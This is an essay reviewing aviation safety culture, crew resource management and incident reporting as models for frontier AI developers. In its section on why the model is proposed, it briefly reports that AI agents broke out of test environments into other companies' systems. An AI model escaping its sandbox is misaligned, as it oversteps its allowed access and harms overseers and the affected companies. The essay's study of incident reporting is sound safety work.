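# Aviation Safety Management Systems and Crew Resource Management as Models of Safety Culture for AI Developers

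## What aviation means by safety culture

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how people in an organization act when safety conflicts with other goals, such as a schedule or a budget. Since the 1970s, commercial aviation has deliberately tried to shape those habits. Airlines train junior pilots to challenge their captains, pilots report their own mistakes in confidence and with some protection from punishment, and companies run formal programs to find hazards before they cause accidents. Hospitals and railways have borrowed these practices. Some people now want frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to borrow them too.

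The term "safety culture" came into wide use through nuclear power. In a 1988 report, two years after the Chernobyl explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency called for plant safety to get attention "as an overriding priority". James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, complained in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that this described an ideal without explaining how to reach it. His chapter tried to explain how, and it became aviation's standard account of the subject. Reason used the term only for cultures that work. CASA's *Safety culture* (2021), a booklet for pilots from Australia's aviation regulator, takes the neutral view that every organization has a safety culture and some have better ones than others. Comparing companies requires the neutral sense because it allows a safety culture to be bad.

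Accidents are too rare to keep an airline wary. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Warns of Rising Risk in Mixed-Use Airspace Near Busy Airports* (2026) counts 101 airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, 12 of them fatal, so most airlines go through most years without an accident. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, cites the organizational theorist Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Safety takes constant effort, but people see only that nothing happened and conclude that nothing will. Reason's remedy was to replace the missing accident data with data from regular checks and from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

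Reason's opening evidence that culture matters was the difference in risk between airlines. In 1995, a passenger's chance of being on a flight with at least one death varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews. He thought culture probably explained the "lion's share" of the gap, but this is a guess. The figures do not separate culture from money, airports, weather or the quality of the national regulator, and Reason conceded that national and company resources play a part.

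### Reason's five components

Reason divided safety culture into five components. Four of them (reporting, just, flexible and learning) interact to produce the fifth, an informed culture, which for his purposes was the same thing as a safety culture. NASA, the US regulator and Boeing all use the scheme, as did the experts who reviewed Boeing for the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. (An ODA lets a manufacturer's own employees do some certification work on the regulator's behalf.)

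In an **informed** culture, the people who manage and operate the system know its current condition, human as well as technical. Reason cites British Airways, which scanned the flight data recorder of every flight for events outside safe norms. Each month, technical managers and pilots' union representatives discussed the more serious events. If an event was serious enough, the union representative had to talk to the crew, but never told management who they were.

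Flight recorders capture what an aircraft did but very little about why. To learn why, a company needs a **reporting** culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. British Airways required its flight crews to report any safety-related event, and from 1992 it also invited each pilot who filed a report to complete a confidential questionnaire on the human side of the incident. The first version asked yes-or-no questions about "slips" and "mistakes". Pilots found it negative in tone and did not understand the technical distinction between the two terms, so in 1995 the airline switched to open questions and had a dozen volunteer flight crew analysts do the classifying. The filing rate for the required reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number that the airline graded as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early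 1995. Together these trends are encouraging, though the airline did its own grading and Reason gives no other carrier for comparison.

He also cites a less favorable result from Sweden, where a new incident-reporting scheme brought more suggestions from workers but no significant drop in accidents. After researchers trained the participants to recognize and interpret incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent. The Swedish work dealt mainly with injuries to individual workers, which differ in kind from the airliner crash Reason had in mind, but it does show that a reporting form achieves little when staff are unsure what to put on it.

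Few people confess to an error if they expect punishment for it, and a reporting culture therefore depends on a **just** one. Just culture is a rule of treatment: the organization does not punish honest mistakes, and does punish recklessness and deliberate violations. Reason rejected the simpler "no-blame" rule. A small share of unsafe acts are egregious, he argued, and staff who watch the habitual rule-breakers get away with it stop believing in the system. The difficulty is where to draw the line, and he proposed a sequence of questions:

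- Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage and probably a matter for the courts.
- Was the person under the influence of an unauthorized drug or alcohol, and if so, was there a medical reason?
- Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable and correct, the act may be reckless. If it was unworkable, the fault lies mostly with the system.
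- Would a comparable colleague, seeing events as they looked at the time, probably have done the same? Reason took this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, blame is inappropriate. If it is no, poor training or selection may still explain the error, and only without such an explanation does negligence come into question.

Blame can be hard to assign, as it was when a Boeing 747 descended toward Nairobi in September 1974. The co-pilot misheard a clearance to 7,500 feet as 5,000 and set the autopilot to that altitude, which would have put the aircraft some 300 feet below the level of the airfield. The crew came out of cloud a little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain recovered. The substitution test alone might well excuse a misheard number, but the co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm, without authorization, with drugs that cause drowsiness.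 Reason placed him in a gray area, more culpable than a colleague who simply misheard and less culpable than one who had been drinking. Reason thought that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, an estimate he based on experience rather than a count.

A **flexible** culture lets authority move to whoever knows most when pressure rises, then return to the normal hierarchy afterward. In Reason's best example, Berkeley researchers watched air traffic controllers reroute aircraft bound for three major airports and seven smaller fields and bases after a sudden wind shift. Controllers gathered around the radar screens and traded advice, and the most experienced of them led the decisions rather than their supervisors, who held the formal authority. His cockpit example, an invented incident, shows the opposite. A co-pilot, overloaded while taxiing out at a busy airfield, cannot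 bring himself to tell the captain. He skips the checks before takeoff, and as the crew sets takeoff power, a horn warns them that the flaps are not out. The Berkeley group studied only organizations with very good records, so its work cannot show that rigid organizations do worse. Reason also noted that these organizations were either military or full of people with military backgrounds, and he suspected that their strict discipline made it safe to relax the hierarchy.

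The last component is a **learning** culture, meaning the competence to draw the right conclusions from all this information and the will to act on them. Reason considered it the easiest to engineer and the hardest to make work, because acting always competes with something more pressing. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on a night approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, narrowly missed the terrain and found out only after landing. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that the crew told United's new internal reporting program, and the company warned all its pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same misjudgment at the same place and flew into a mountain, killing everyone aboard.

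Half a century later, the industry had channels for sharing safety information but could still fail to act on it. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, the head of the US aviation regulator acknowledged to a Senate subcommittee that there had been warning signals in the airspace system before the collision. He said the data had been available but nobody had acted on them.

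### Whether a culture can be built

The idea of copying aviation rests on Reason's 1997 claim that a safety culture "can be socially engineered by identifying and fabricating its essential components". He was taking a side in a debate among social scientists over whether culture is something an organization *has*, such as practices and controls, or something it *is*, the beliefs of its members. Managers tend to hold the first view and academics the second. Reason sided with the managers because he thought that nobody can reliably change adults' values by persuasion, whereas a company can change what its people do each day, and people tend to come to believe in what they do. If he is right, another industry can adopt aviation's practices and expect the beliefs to follow.

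People who quote Reason's claim that a safety culture "can be engineered" usually understate how much he hedged it. At the end of the same chapter, he imagined a manager checking off the components: a reporting system, a fair disciplinary procedure, and some latitude for supervisors. Reason answered that having the components is not enough, and that a company convinced it has a good safety culture is almost certainly mistaken. *Safety culture* (Bisbey et al., 2019) later reviewed the competing models and found it still unclear how the different elements of an organization affect its safety culture. Reason's claim is therefore better read as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism than as a finding.

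### The practices and the bodies behind them

Aviation builds its safety culture mainly through three practices. Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use all available people and information, including challenges from junior members, and supports the flexible component. Confidential reporting lets staff describe errors and hazards to someone who will conceal their identity. It supports the reporting component and depends on a just culture. A safety management system (SMS) is a formal, organization-wide process for finding hazards, controlling their risk, checking the controls and training staff, and it supports the learning and informed components.

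The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards that member states write into their own rules. According to its safety manual, as quoted in the FAA panel's report, an organization that meets every safety management requirement but lacks a positive safety culture "is likely to underperform".

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States. It licenses pilots, certifies aircraft, punishes violations and runs air traffic control. The FAA set up a voluntary reporting program in April 1975 but, according to NASA, soon recognized that its enforcement role would keep people from trusting it. It asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976 and removes names and other identifying details before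 passing anything on. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the limits of this protection. A pilot who reports in time can avoid the penalty for an inadvertent violation but not for a deliberate one, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes a recent FAA final order, first proposed in August 2025, that sets similar limits for another reporting channel. The order keeps certain volunteered safety information from public release, except where it involves reckless conduct, intentional falsification, substance abuse or possible crime.

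The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent. Congress separated it from the department in 1974 because, as the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains, an accident may expose failings in the system the department runs and regulates. The Reagan National collision exposed such failings. The NTSB's investigation led to 50 recommendations and then to a bill. According to Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026), the bill addresses, among other matters, deficiencies in the FAA's own safety culture, which an investigator inside the regulator would have found harder to criticize.

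### Why people propose the model for AI

AI developers have begun to have their own incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points to AI agents that recently broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. It argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such events, investigates them independently or passes on the lessons. Aviation was in a similar position in 1974, when United's warning did not reach other airlines. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's reporting system as a precedent for sharing AI incidents confidentially.

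### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on whether aviation's practices are worth copying varies widely in quality. Accident investigations give the most detail. Investigators can often establish what a co-pilot saw and whether he spoke up, but they study only flights that went wrong, so they cannot tell how often co-pilots stay silent in similar situations without any harm resulting. Experiments can show that training changes what crews do, usually in a simulator, but they can hardly show that it prevents crashes, because crashes are too rare to use as an outcome measure.

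Surveys record what pilots say they believe, but pilots do not always act on those beliefs. Cockpit observers see something closer to ordinary behavior, although crews know they are being watched. Voluntary reports reveal hazards that no one else would have noticed, but NASA warns against treating them as a representative sample. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust in the reporting system, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

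Audits and official inquiries examine the company rather than the crew. An audit can establish whether a safety management system exists and whether staff understand it. The FAA panel on Boeing had more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, but non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary material out of its report, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. An inquiry with legal powers can obtain internal messages that a company would not volunteer, though it usually starts after a disaster, when the warning signs look more obvious than they did beforehand.

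Other industries' attempts to copy aviation are the most relevant to AI developers because they test whether the practices work outside aviation. Their results are also the hardest to interpret. A hospital that adopts crew training, for example, often changes its checklists, staffing and management in the same years, and any improvement may come from those changes.

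## Accident investigations and the captain's authority

Crew resource management grew out of accidents in which the crew had the information needed to save the aircraft but did not use it. In some, a junior crew member noticed the problem, asked about it or hinted at it, and then let the captain carry on. Aviation psychologists call the difference in perceived power between senior and junior crew members the authority gradient. When it is steep, the junior may keep quiet. The standard examples are the crashes at Tenerife in 1977 and Portland, Oregon, in 1978, because in both cases a recorder preserved what the crew said.

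### Tenerife, 1977

On March 27, 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport in the Canary Islands forced arriving flights to divert to the neighboring island of Tenerife. Two of them were Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan American. When Las Palmas reopened, parked aircraft were blocking the taxiway at Tenerife, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway. The KLM aircraft went first and turned around at the far end to take off. The Pan Am aircraft followed, its crew looking for their exit. Low cloud had drifted over the field, so the controllers could see neither aircraft.

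The FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* reproduces the recordings. At the end of the runway, the KLM co-pilot told his captain that they did not yet have air traffic control clearance. The captain said he knew and told him to ask. The controller then gave them the route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The captain started the takeoff while the co-pilot was still reading the route back. The co-pilot did not object again. He ended his message by saying that they were "now at takeoff", which the controller apparently took to mean that KLM was in position and waiting.

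The controller answered "Okay" and, two seconds later, told KLM to stand by. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, and for almost four seconds the KLM crew heard mostly a shrill noise. The next exchange was audible in the KLM cockpit. The controller asked Pan Am to report when it was clear of the runway, and Pan Am agreed. KLM's flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew, asked whether Pan Am was not clear. The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither junior crew member said anything more, and about 13 seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

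*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, lists the captain's reply as one of four parts of the "fundamental cause". The other three were that he took off without clearance, disobeyed the instruction to stand by, and did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway. The investigators thought his "great prestige" had perhaps made it hard for his juniors to imagine him making such a large error.

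The investigators wrote "perhaps" themselves, and the caution is important because everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died, so nobody could ask the flight engineer why he let the matter drop. He had a few seconds during the takeoff roll, and the captain had just assured him that the runway was clear. The crew were also under pressure to leave. New Dutch rules exposed a captain to prosecution if his crew exceeded their duty hours, and visibility was close to the legal minimum for takeoff. The radio message was also ambiguous. When the investigators first heard the tower tape, hardly any of them understood that KLM was taking off. The captain's standing may explain why the crew missed their last chance to stop, but it does not explain why they were taking off with another aircraft on the runway.

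### United 173, 1978

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland when its landing gear dropped with a thump and the aircraft yawed to the right. A corroded rod had let the right main gear fall freely, which disabled the switch that signals to the cockpit that the gear is locked. The crew broke off the approach and circled at 5,000 feet. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), they began with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, which gave them about an hour.

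Mechanical indicators on the wings showed that both main gears were down and locked, and United's manual let the captain land at his discretion in that case. The NTSB believed he could have landed safely 30 to 40 minutes after the fault appeared. He preferred to give the flight attendants time to prepare the passengers for an emergency landing and set them no deadline. About half an hour into the hold, he told United's maintenance center that he had 7,000 pounds of fuel left and would keep holding for another 15 or 20 minutes.

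From then on the crew discussed fuel repeatedly. The co-pilot asked the flight engineer how much they had, and the engineer said 5,000 pounds. Soon afterward the co-pilot asked the captain, who gave the same figure, and lights began to blink because the tanks were getting low. The captain then asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air. "Fifteen minutes?" the co-pilot asked. The engineer said that this would "really run us low on fuel here", but the plan did not change, and he worked out the figures.

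With about 4,000 pounds of fuel left, the captain sent the engineer back to check on the cabin's preparation and talked with the co-pilot about brakes and evacuation. The engineer returned about four minutes later and reported about 3,000 pounds, "and that's it". The captain replied with instructions for the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on touchdown. They were then about five nautical miles from the airport, but they flew away from it again while they tested the landing gear warning horn. When the co-pilot said they were about to lose an engine, the captain asked why. They were about 19 miles out by the time he requested an approach. The aircraft came down in a suburb six miles short of the airport, and ten people died.

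The NTSB found that the accident happened because the captain did not monitor the fuel or respond to what his crew told him about it. It found that the other two crew members contributed by failing either to grasp how critical the fuel state was or to get their concern across to him. It also wrote that a captain's stature and management style may put subtle pressure on a crew to think as he does.

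That "either … or" leaves open whether the captain's authority was the problem. It was if the juniors understood the danger but could not bring themselves to say so, but not if they failed to understand it. The transcript gives some support to both readings. The engineer warned that fifteen minutes was too long, but a few minutes before the crash he remarked that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden", which sounds more like surprise at his gauges than an earlier fear of speaking up. The NTSB also noted that apparently nobody had the specific job of monitoring fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear. Giving someone that job would have helped on either reading.

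### From the inquiry to the classroom

After the Portland accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA have its inspectors urge airlines to train crews in flight deck management, teaching captains the merits of participative management and other crew members assertiveness. The board adopted its report on June 7, 1979. Less than three weeks later, NASA and the airlines met in San Francisco for a workshop on resource management on the flight deck. A review of jet accidents worldwide from 1968 to 1976 had already identified more than 60 in which a breakdown in crew coordination played a significant role.

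The encyclopedia article *Crew resource management* credits the term, originally "cockpit resource management", to John Lauber, a NASA psychologist who had studied crew communication for several years. The training was meant to leave the chain of command intact. In *Social Psychology on the Flight Deck*, Robert Helmreich argued that personality and situation together determine how a crew responds, and that the most useful evidence would come from watching full crews fly whole missions. Most of the later research followed that advice. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted that people had been asking since the workshop whether the training worked.

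United is usually named as the first airline to start a comprehensive crew resource management program, in 1981. Sellards, in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*, dates his own airline's program to 1979, so United was first only if USAir's program doesn't count as comprehensive.

United's training received its best-known credit after the crash of Flight 232 on July 19, 1989. The DC-10's tail engine broke apart and cut all the hydraulic lines, which left the pilots without any of their normal flight controls. Captain Al Haynes brought an off-duty United instructor, who was traveling as a passenger, into the cockpit and had him work the throttles so that the crew could steer by adding power on one side or the other. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 112 died and 184 survived. Haynes credited the training, and the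 NTSB also saw the crew's cooperation as evidence of the training's value.

Everyone aboard would plausibly have died if the captain had insisted on doing everything himself, but this is a single crew with nothing to compare it to, and luck played a part. The NTSB had other pilots try the approach in a simulator and concluded that touching down at a chosen point and speed was largely a matter of chance.

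### Thirty-seven accidents

In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined whether Portland was typical. Larger US airlines had 293 accidents from 1978 through 1990. The NTSB had carried out major investigations of 75 of these and cited the crew in 37, including Portland. Its analysts reviewed the files on those 37 accidents and identified 302 errors. Seventy were failures by one crew member to catch or challenge another's error, and at least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 19 accidents, such a failure came after the last error that the NTSB had called a cause, often at the crew's final chance to avoid the crash.

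Captains and co-pilots usually take turns flying, so each should be at the controls on about half of all flights. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Captains normally do the taxiing and may keep the bad-weather flights for themselves, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which a reason like these might explain why the captain was flying. The captain had been flying in 13 of the remaining 15. The co-pilot was flying in too few accidents for the NTSB to compare the two groups, so it declined to draw the obvious inference that an error is more dangerous when the person who makes it outranks the person checking it.

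The kinds of error that went unchallenged do suggest that the captain's authority was a factor. Poor tactical decisions made up 22 percent of the errors that a colleague could have caught, but 40 percent of those that nobody challenged. Many were failures to act, such as a captain not abandoning an unstable approach. A co-pilot can point out a forgotten switch without giving offense, but telling a captain to abandon a landing questions his judgment. There is also no obvious moment to say it, because nothing has visibly happened.

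But as at Portland, the NTSB could not tell whether the silent crew members had missed the error or had seen it and said nothing. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, by Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, cites an ICAO review of 24 accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. In half of them, the crew had not monitored properly. Some of what looks like deference in an accident report is probably inattention, which assertiveness training would do little to fix.

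Inexperience is another possible explanation. More than half of the co-pilots for whom the NTSB had data were in their first year in that position at the airline. In 7 of 16 accidents, the captain and co-pilot were on their first flight together, compared with an estimated 3 to 11 percent of flights at four airlines that the NTSB used for comparison. New colleagues might be shyer with each other or less practiced at working together.

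The NTSB recommended that the FAA require CRM training and have crews practice challenging each other in simulators. It suggested that one pilot could make a deliberate mistake for the other to catch. Lauber was by then one of the five board members who adopted the study. His presence does not discredit the counts, but it means that at least one person behind the recommendation had a stake in CRM.

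Classifying errors also takes judgment, and another agency found a much lower rate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 through 1995 and judged that pilots had contributed to about 30 percent of them. In at least a third of those, it found that crews had failed to apply CRM principles, compared with the NTSB's 84 percent for failures to monitor or challenge. The samples and definitions differ, so the two numbers do not contradict each other, but neither reliably measures how often hierarchy causes crashes. One of GAO's examples was the 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people. The captain gave a wrong order during a sudden wind shift, and the co-pilot did not question it. The airline, USAir, had started its CRM program fifteen years earlier, according to Sellards.

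### Korean Air and national culture

In August 1997, a Korean Air 747 flew into a hill on approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The NTSB found that the captain had mishandled the approach and that the co-pilot and flight engineer had failed to monitor and cross-check him. It also cited the captain's fatigue, the airline's training, and the FAA's restriction of a ground system that should have warned of the low altitude. In December 1999, a Korean Air cargo 747 banked steeply into the ground after taking off from Stansted, near London. The captain's attitude display had failed. The flight engineer called out the bank, but the co-pilot, who had a working display, said nothing. British investigators advised the airline to adapt its imported CRM material to Korean culture.

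Korean Air then overhauled its flight operations. It hired a former Delta executive to run them, brought in foreign instructors and put more emphasis on English, and it had no fatal crash in the two decades that followed. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the story famous in *Outliers* (2008). He argued that Korean habits of deference, built into the language, had kept junior pilots from speaking plainly, and that speaking English freed them from those habits. A 2013 post on the blog *Ask a Korean!* replied that Gladwell had quoted the Guam transcript selectively and relied on a stereotype.

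The accident record only partly supports Gladwell. The KLM crew was Dutch, and the NTSB's 37 crews all flew for US airlines, so a captain's colleagues can fail to stop him even when they are not speaking Korean. National culture may still make the authority gradient steeper in some places than in others. Korean Air's recovery cannot settle whether it does, because the airline's management, instructors, training and language policy all changed within a few years.

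### The flights nobody investigated

The figure of 31 out of 37 accidents is less striking than it looks. The NTSB chose accidents in which the crew had made serious errors, and an error that a colleague catches in time rarely ends in an accident. If co-pilots caught 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, the crashes would come from the hundredth, and investigators would still find a failure to challenge in most of them. The NTSB acknowledged that it could not compare behavior on accident flights with behavior on successful ones. It could estimate from airline schedules how often newly paired pilots fly together, but nobody recorded how often co-pilots had doubts.

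Hindsight distorts the individual cases as well. Readers of the Portland transcript know that the fuel will run out, so each mention of it reads like a warning. The crew heard the same remarks scattered among questions about brakes, flashlights, circuit breakers and nervous passengers. "Fifteen minutes?" may have been a challenge to the captain's plan or a request to confirm a number. The recording preserves the words and their order, which is enough to show how a doubt can fail to reach the person who needs to hear it, but not what the speaker meant or whether a trained crew would have done better.

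## Experiments and training studies of crew resource management

To find out whether CRM training works, researchers have tested crews in simulators, questioned pilots before and after courses, and compared accident rates before and after an organization introduced the training. These studies provide fairly good evidence that CRM training changes how crews behave soon after a course, but much weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

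### What crews learn

Regulators require CRM training for pilots and cabin crew, but its content varies. The US Navy, which introduced it in the late 1980s, teaches seven skills: decision making, adaptability, situational awareness (knowing what is happening to the aircraft and around it), mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Every naval aviator must complete ground training and a CRM evaluation in a real or simulated flight once a year, according to *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012).

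Crews use briefings to prepare for disagreement. Before departure and again before the approach, the pilots agree on what they will do and what would make them stop. For example, the captain might say that they will abandon the landing if they are more than ten knots too fast at 1,000 feet. The captain has then accepted the co-pilot's challenge in advance, when nobody's pride is at stake. If the captain only asks the co-pilot to mention anything unusual, the co-pilot has to judge what counts as unusual.

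The pilots also divide the work into flying and monitoring, and either the captain or the co-pilot may do either job. The monitoring pilot compares the instruments with the plan, calls out departures from the agreed speed, height or path, reads the checklists and usually handles the radio. So when the captain is flying, correcting the captain is one of the co-pilot's assigned duties.

Graded assertion is a series of increasingly forceful steps that the monitoring pilot can take when a call gets no response. One common version has four steps, which pilots remember as PACE: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose the captain is flying the approach and the aircraft is 25 knots too fast as it passes 1,000 feet. The co-pilot probes by asking, "Are you happy with the speed?" The captain says the aircraft is slowing, but it isn't. The co-pilot then alerts him to the problem and its likely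 result, saying, "We're still 25 knots fast, and we'll land long." If the captain continues the approach, the co-pilot challenges him directly and tells him what to do, saying, "Captain, we're not stable. Go around." The emergency step is a last resort, in which the co-pilot says, "I have control," adds power and climbs away.

An airliner descends the last 1,000 feet in little more than a minute, so the co-pilot has perhaps fifteen seconds for each step and may have to skip one. The sequence helps because a polite question is easy to ask and both pilots know that the next step is standard procedure rather than a personal attack. On United 173, the flight engineer's warning about fuel did not go beyond the alert step.

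Crews practice these skills in line-oriented flight training (LOFT), a simulator session that reproduces a whole trip. The crew prepares for the flight, talks to an instructor who plays the air traffic controller, and deals with a fault in real time. The instructor does not intervene when the crew makes mistakes. In the debriefing, the instructor asks the pilots what they noticed and why they acted as they did.

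Such a session is harder to judge than a landing. In 1990, Helmreich and colleagues described a rating form with 15 scores for each crew member and 10 for the crew as a whole, or 55 for a crew of three. Observers found it cumbersome, and the individual scores added little, so the researchers cut the form to 17 ratings of the whole crew, including briefings, inquiry, advocacy and critique. About a fifth of the pilots they surveyed already knew something about the scenario before flying it, and a third of those pilots said this had made the session less useful.

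An industry without flight simulators may still be able to copy this part of CRM. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026), a review from Cranfield and Delft universities, cites work suggesting that simpler simulations, if carefully designed, can teach coordination as well as a realistic cockpit, or better.

### Crews in the simulator

Two NASA simulator experiments helped persuade researchers that crew coordination deserved attention. They tested whether crews with similar technical qualifications can perform very differently depending on how they work together, which is the assumption behind CRM training. Neither experiment tested the training itself.

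In the first study, *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, Ruffell Smith (1979) had crews fly a complete airline scenario at two levels of workload while he recorded their actions, the state of the aircraft and their heart rates. Crews made more errors on average when the workload was higher, but the number varied greatly from crew to crew. Errors were associated with vigilance times and the number of days since the pilots had last flown, but not with higher heart rates. The variation between crews was the finding that mattered for CRM, because it meant that something other than the difficulty of the flight could explain which crews got into trouble. Helmreich later drew on the study when he wrote a questionnaire about cockpit attitudes.

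*Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* describes a 1986 study of fatigue by Foushee and colleagues, in which 20 volunteer crews of twin-engine jets flew a simulated trip with an unexpected mechanical fault that sharply raised their workload. Half flew it within two or three hours of finishing three days of busy short-haul duty, and the other half after at least three days off duty. The crews coming off duty were significantly more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated their performance significantly better on several points relevant to safety. Members of these crews also talked to each other more.

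The explanation seems to be that most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, whereas the rested pilots had usually not flown with each other recently. The blog Isegoria quotes an account of what appears to be the same experiment, in which the tired crews also made fewer serious operational errors. When the researchers reanalyzed their data, they found that recent experience together mattered far more than fatigue.

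That finding fits the NTSB's review of 37 accidents, in which newly paired crews were more common than airline schedules would predict. But the experiment was small, with about ten crews on each side, and the researchers assigned crews by duty rather than familiarity, separating the two effects only afterward. A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar crews, with both rested and tired crews in each group. If the result holds, airlines might get part of what they want from CRM by keeping crews together for longer. Airlines constantly mix their crews, however, so the training has to give near strangers a common way of working from the first flight.

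### What changes after a course

Evaluations of the training itself usually follow a scheme by Donald Kirkpatrick, which covers four outcomes: whether trainees liked the course, whether their attitudes or knowledge changed, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organization gets the result it wanted, which for CRM is fewer accidents. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

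Three reviews applied this scheme to the published studies. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) covered 58 accounts of CRM training in aviation. *Does crew resource management training work?* (Salas, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) added 28 more from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) was a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of separate studies, and 16 studies met its criteria.

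| Review | Reactions | Attitudes and knowledge | Behavior | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salas and colleagues, 2001 | Generally positive | Generally better | Generally better | Could not tell |
| Salas and colleagues, 2006 | Generally positive | Mixed | Mixed | Could not tell |
| O'Connor and colleagues, 2008 | Average of 4 out of 5 | Large effect on attitudes, medium on knowledge | Large effect | Outside the analysis |

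The 2008 figures look the strongest but rest on the fewest studies. The meta-analysis ended by asking researchers to report enough data for others to calculate effect sizes, which suggests that many evaluations had not done so. Studies with clear results may also be more likely to report them fully. The mixed findings of 2006 come from a wider range of workplaces and do not necessarily contradict the later ones, but they are a reason not to assume that every course works.

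The timing of the measurements is a more serious problem. Eight earlier studies of the Navy's program, leaving aside one that shared data with the 2012 evaluation, had an average of 49 participants, most of them helicopter crews, and measured the effects immediately after training. All five naval studies that looked at behavior found more of the behavior the course had taught. But a pilot who has just spent a day on assertiveness and knows that an observer is rating him has good reason to be assertive, so these results don't show whether he would still be assertive a year later with a captain he dislikes.

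The 2012 evaluation was meant to describe a mature program instead of a new one. On a safety survey that the Navy gives its squadrons, about 83 percent of 51,570 responses were in agreement that the local CRM program was improving performance and safety. The share of favorable answers across all questions was 85 percent, so aviators were about as positive about CRM as about everything else on the survey.

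They also knew the material reasonably well. The 172 aviators who took a short multiple-choice test without preparing for it got 73 percent of the usable questions right. On a separate attitude questionnaire, they favored open communication and assertiveness toward seniors, and junior and senior officers did not differ significantly. They were less realistic about stress, tending to think that they performed as well in an emergency as on a normal flight while recognizing that other people did not. A captain who believes this has little reason to welcome a correction under pressure, when he is most likely to need one. The evaluation did not measure behavior in the aircraft, so it does not show whether he would accept one anyway.

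### Pilots who reject the training

Average attitudes can also improve after a course while some pilots' attitudes worsen. Helmreich and colleagues gave pilots a questionnaire before and after CRM seminars and found that attitudes generally moved in the intended direction, but some moved the other way, which they called a "boomerang effect". Among 1,371 respondents at one airline, just under 3 percent became less favorable on communication and coordination, and a similar share on the responsibilities of command. Among 882 in the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command, the figures were 11 and 14 percent. Attitudes on recognizing the effects of stress worsened for about 15 percent of the airline's respondents and 17 percent of the Air Force's.

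Some of this may be noise, since people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice. But the same pilots also rated the seminar less useful and said they were less likely to change how they worked. The researchers worried that the people who rejected the training might have had the worst teamwork to begin with. If so, the average improvement overstates the benefit, because the course did not reach the captains whom co-pilots are most afraid to correct.

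Resistance shaped the history of the training. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, divided it into five generations:

- The first, which they date from United's program of 1981, borrowed from corporate management courses and used psychological tests and games that had nothing to do with flying. Pilots dismissed it as charm school.
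- After a NASA workshop in 1986, the second replaced "cockpit" with "crew" in the name and dealt more with aviation. Some pilots still called it psycho-babble, and the word "synergy" annoyed them in particular.
- The third brought in flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff, which the three psychologists considered necessary but suspected had diluted the original purpose of reducing error.
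- The fourth built CRM into technical training and checklists. Some pilots then described it only as training to make people work together better and could no longer say why that mattered.
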